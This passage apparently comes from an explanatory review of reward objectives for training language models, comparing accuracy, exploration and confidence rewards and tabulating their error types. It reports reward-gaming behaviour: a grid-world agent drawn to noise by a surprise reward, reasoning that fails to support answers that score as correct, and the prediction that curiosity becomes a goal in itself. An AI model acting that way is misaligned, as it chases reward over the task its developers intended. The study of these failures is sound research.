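A mathematics reward doesn't measure a model's other abilities. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward, so they tested the trained models on three sets of knowledge questions, a set of logic puzzles and an instruction-following test.

The model trained using DAPO with a direct bonus scored below the original model on these tests, although it had improved at mathematics. Training with ExpDis avoided the decline. The researchers describe the drops as modest and suspect that larger training runs would cause more damage, but they haven't tested this.

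The novelty bonus also usually made the explorers' reasoning support their final answers less well, though the effect was mild by the last round. Giving the bonus only to correct answers doesn't prevent this kind of error, because an answer can be right even when the reasoning doesn't support it.

### Error types under each objective

In the table, "measured" means that at least one experiment has found the effect, sometimes in a single small study. "Predicted" means that the entry rests on a formula or an argument.

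| Type of error | Accuracy alone | With an exploration reward | With a confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | Measured: stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones | Predicted: fewer, based on a theorem about perplexity bonuses | Measured: better calibration, sometimes with lower accuracy |
| Rare correct answers become unreachable | Measured: in some experiments but not others | Measured: smaller losses or some gains, mostly in single runs | Predicted: possible on hard problems, where low confidence weakens reinforcement |
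| Failure on unfamiliar tasks | Measured: more errors in simulated robots after equal training | Measured: fewer errors, though longer training without curiosity closes most of the gap | Measured: better calibration on code after training on mathematics, with similar accuracy |
| Attraction to noise | Predicted: little, because noise earns no task reward | Measured: severe in a grid world with a surprise reward | Predicted: little, because noise earns no task reward |
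| Reinforcement of strange wrong answers | Predicted: none when all answers are wrong | Predicted: strong under plain GRPO when all answers are wrong | Predicted: when all answers are wrong, training favours the least confident one instead |
| Wrong amount of variety | Measured: fewer different answers to unsolved questions | Measured: an entropy bonus moved outputs further from a target distribution | Untested |
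| Loss of general knowledge | Predicted: possible, because the task reward doesn't measure it | Measured: modest losses with a direct novelty bonus | Predicted: possible, because the reward doesn't measure it |
| Curiosity as a goal in itself | Predicted: less likely | Predicted: more likely | No specific prediction |
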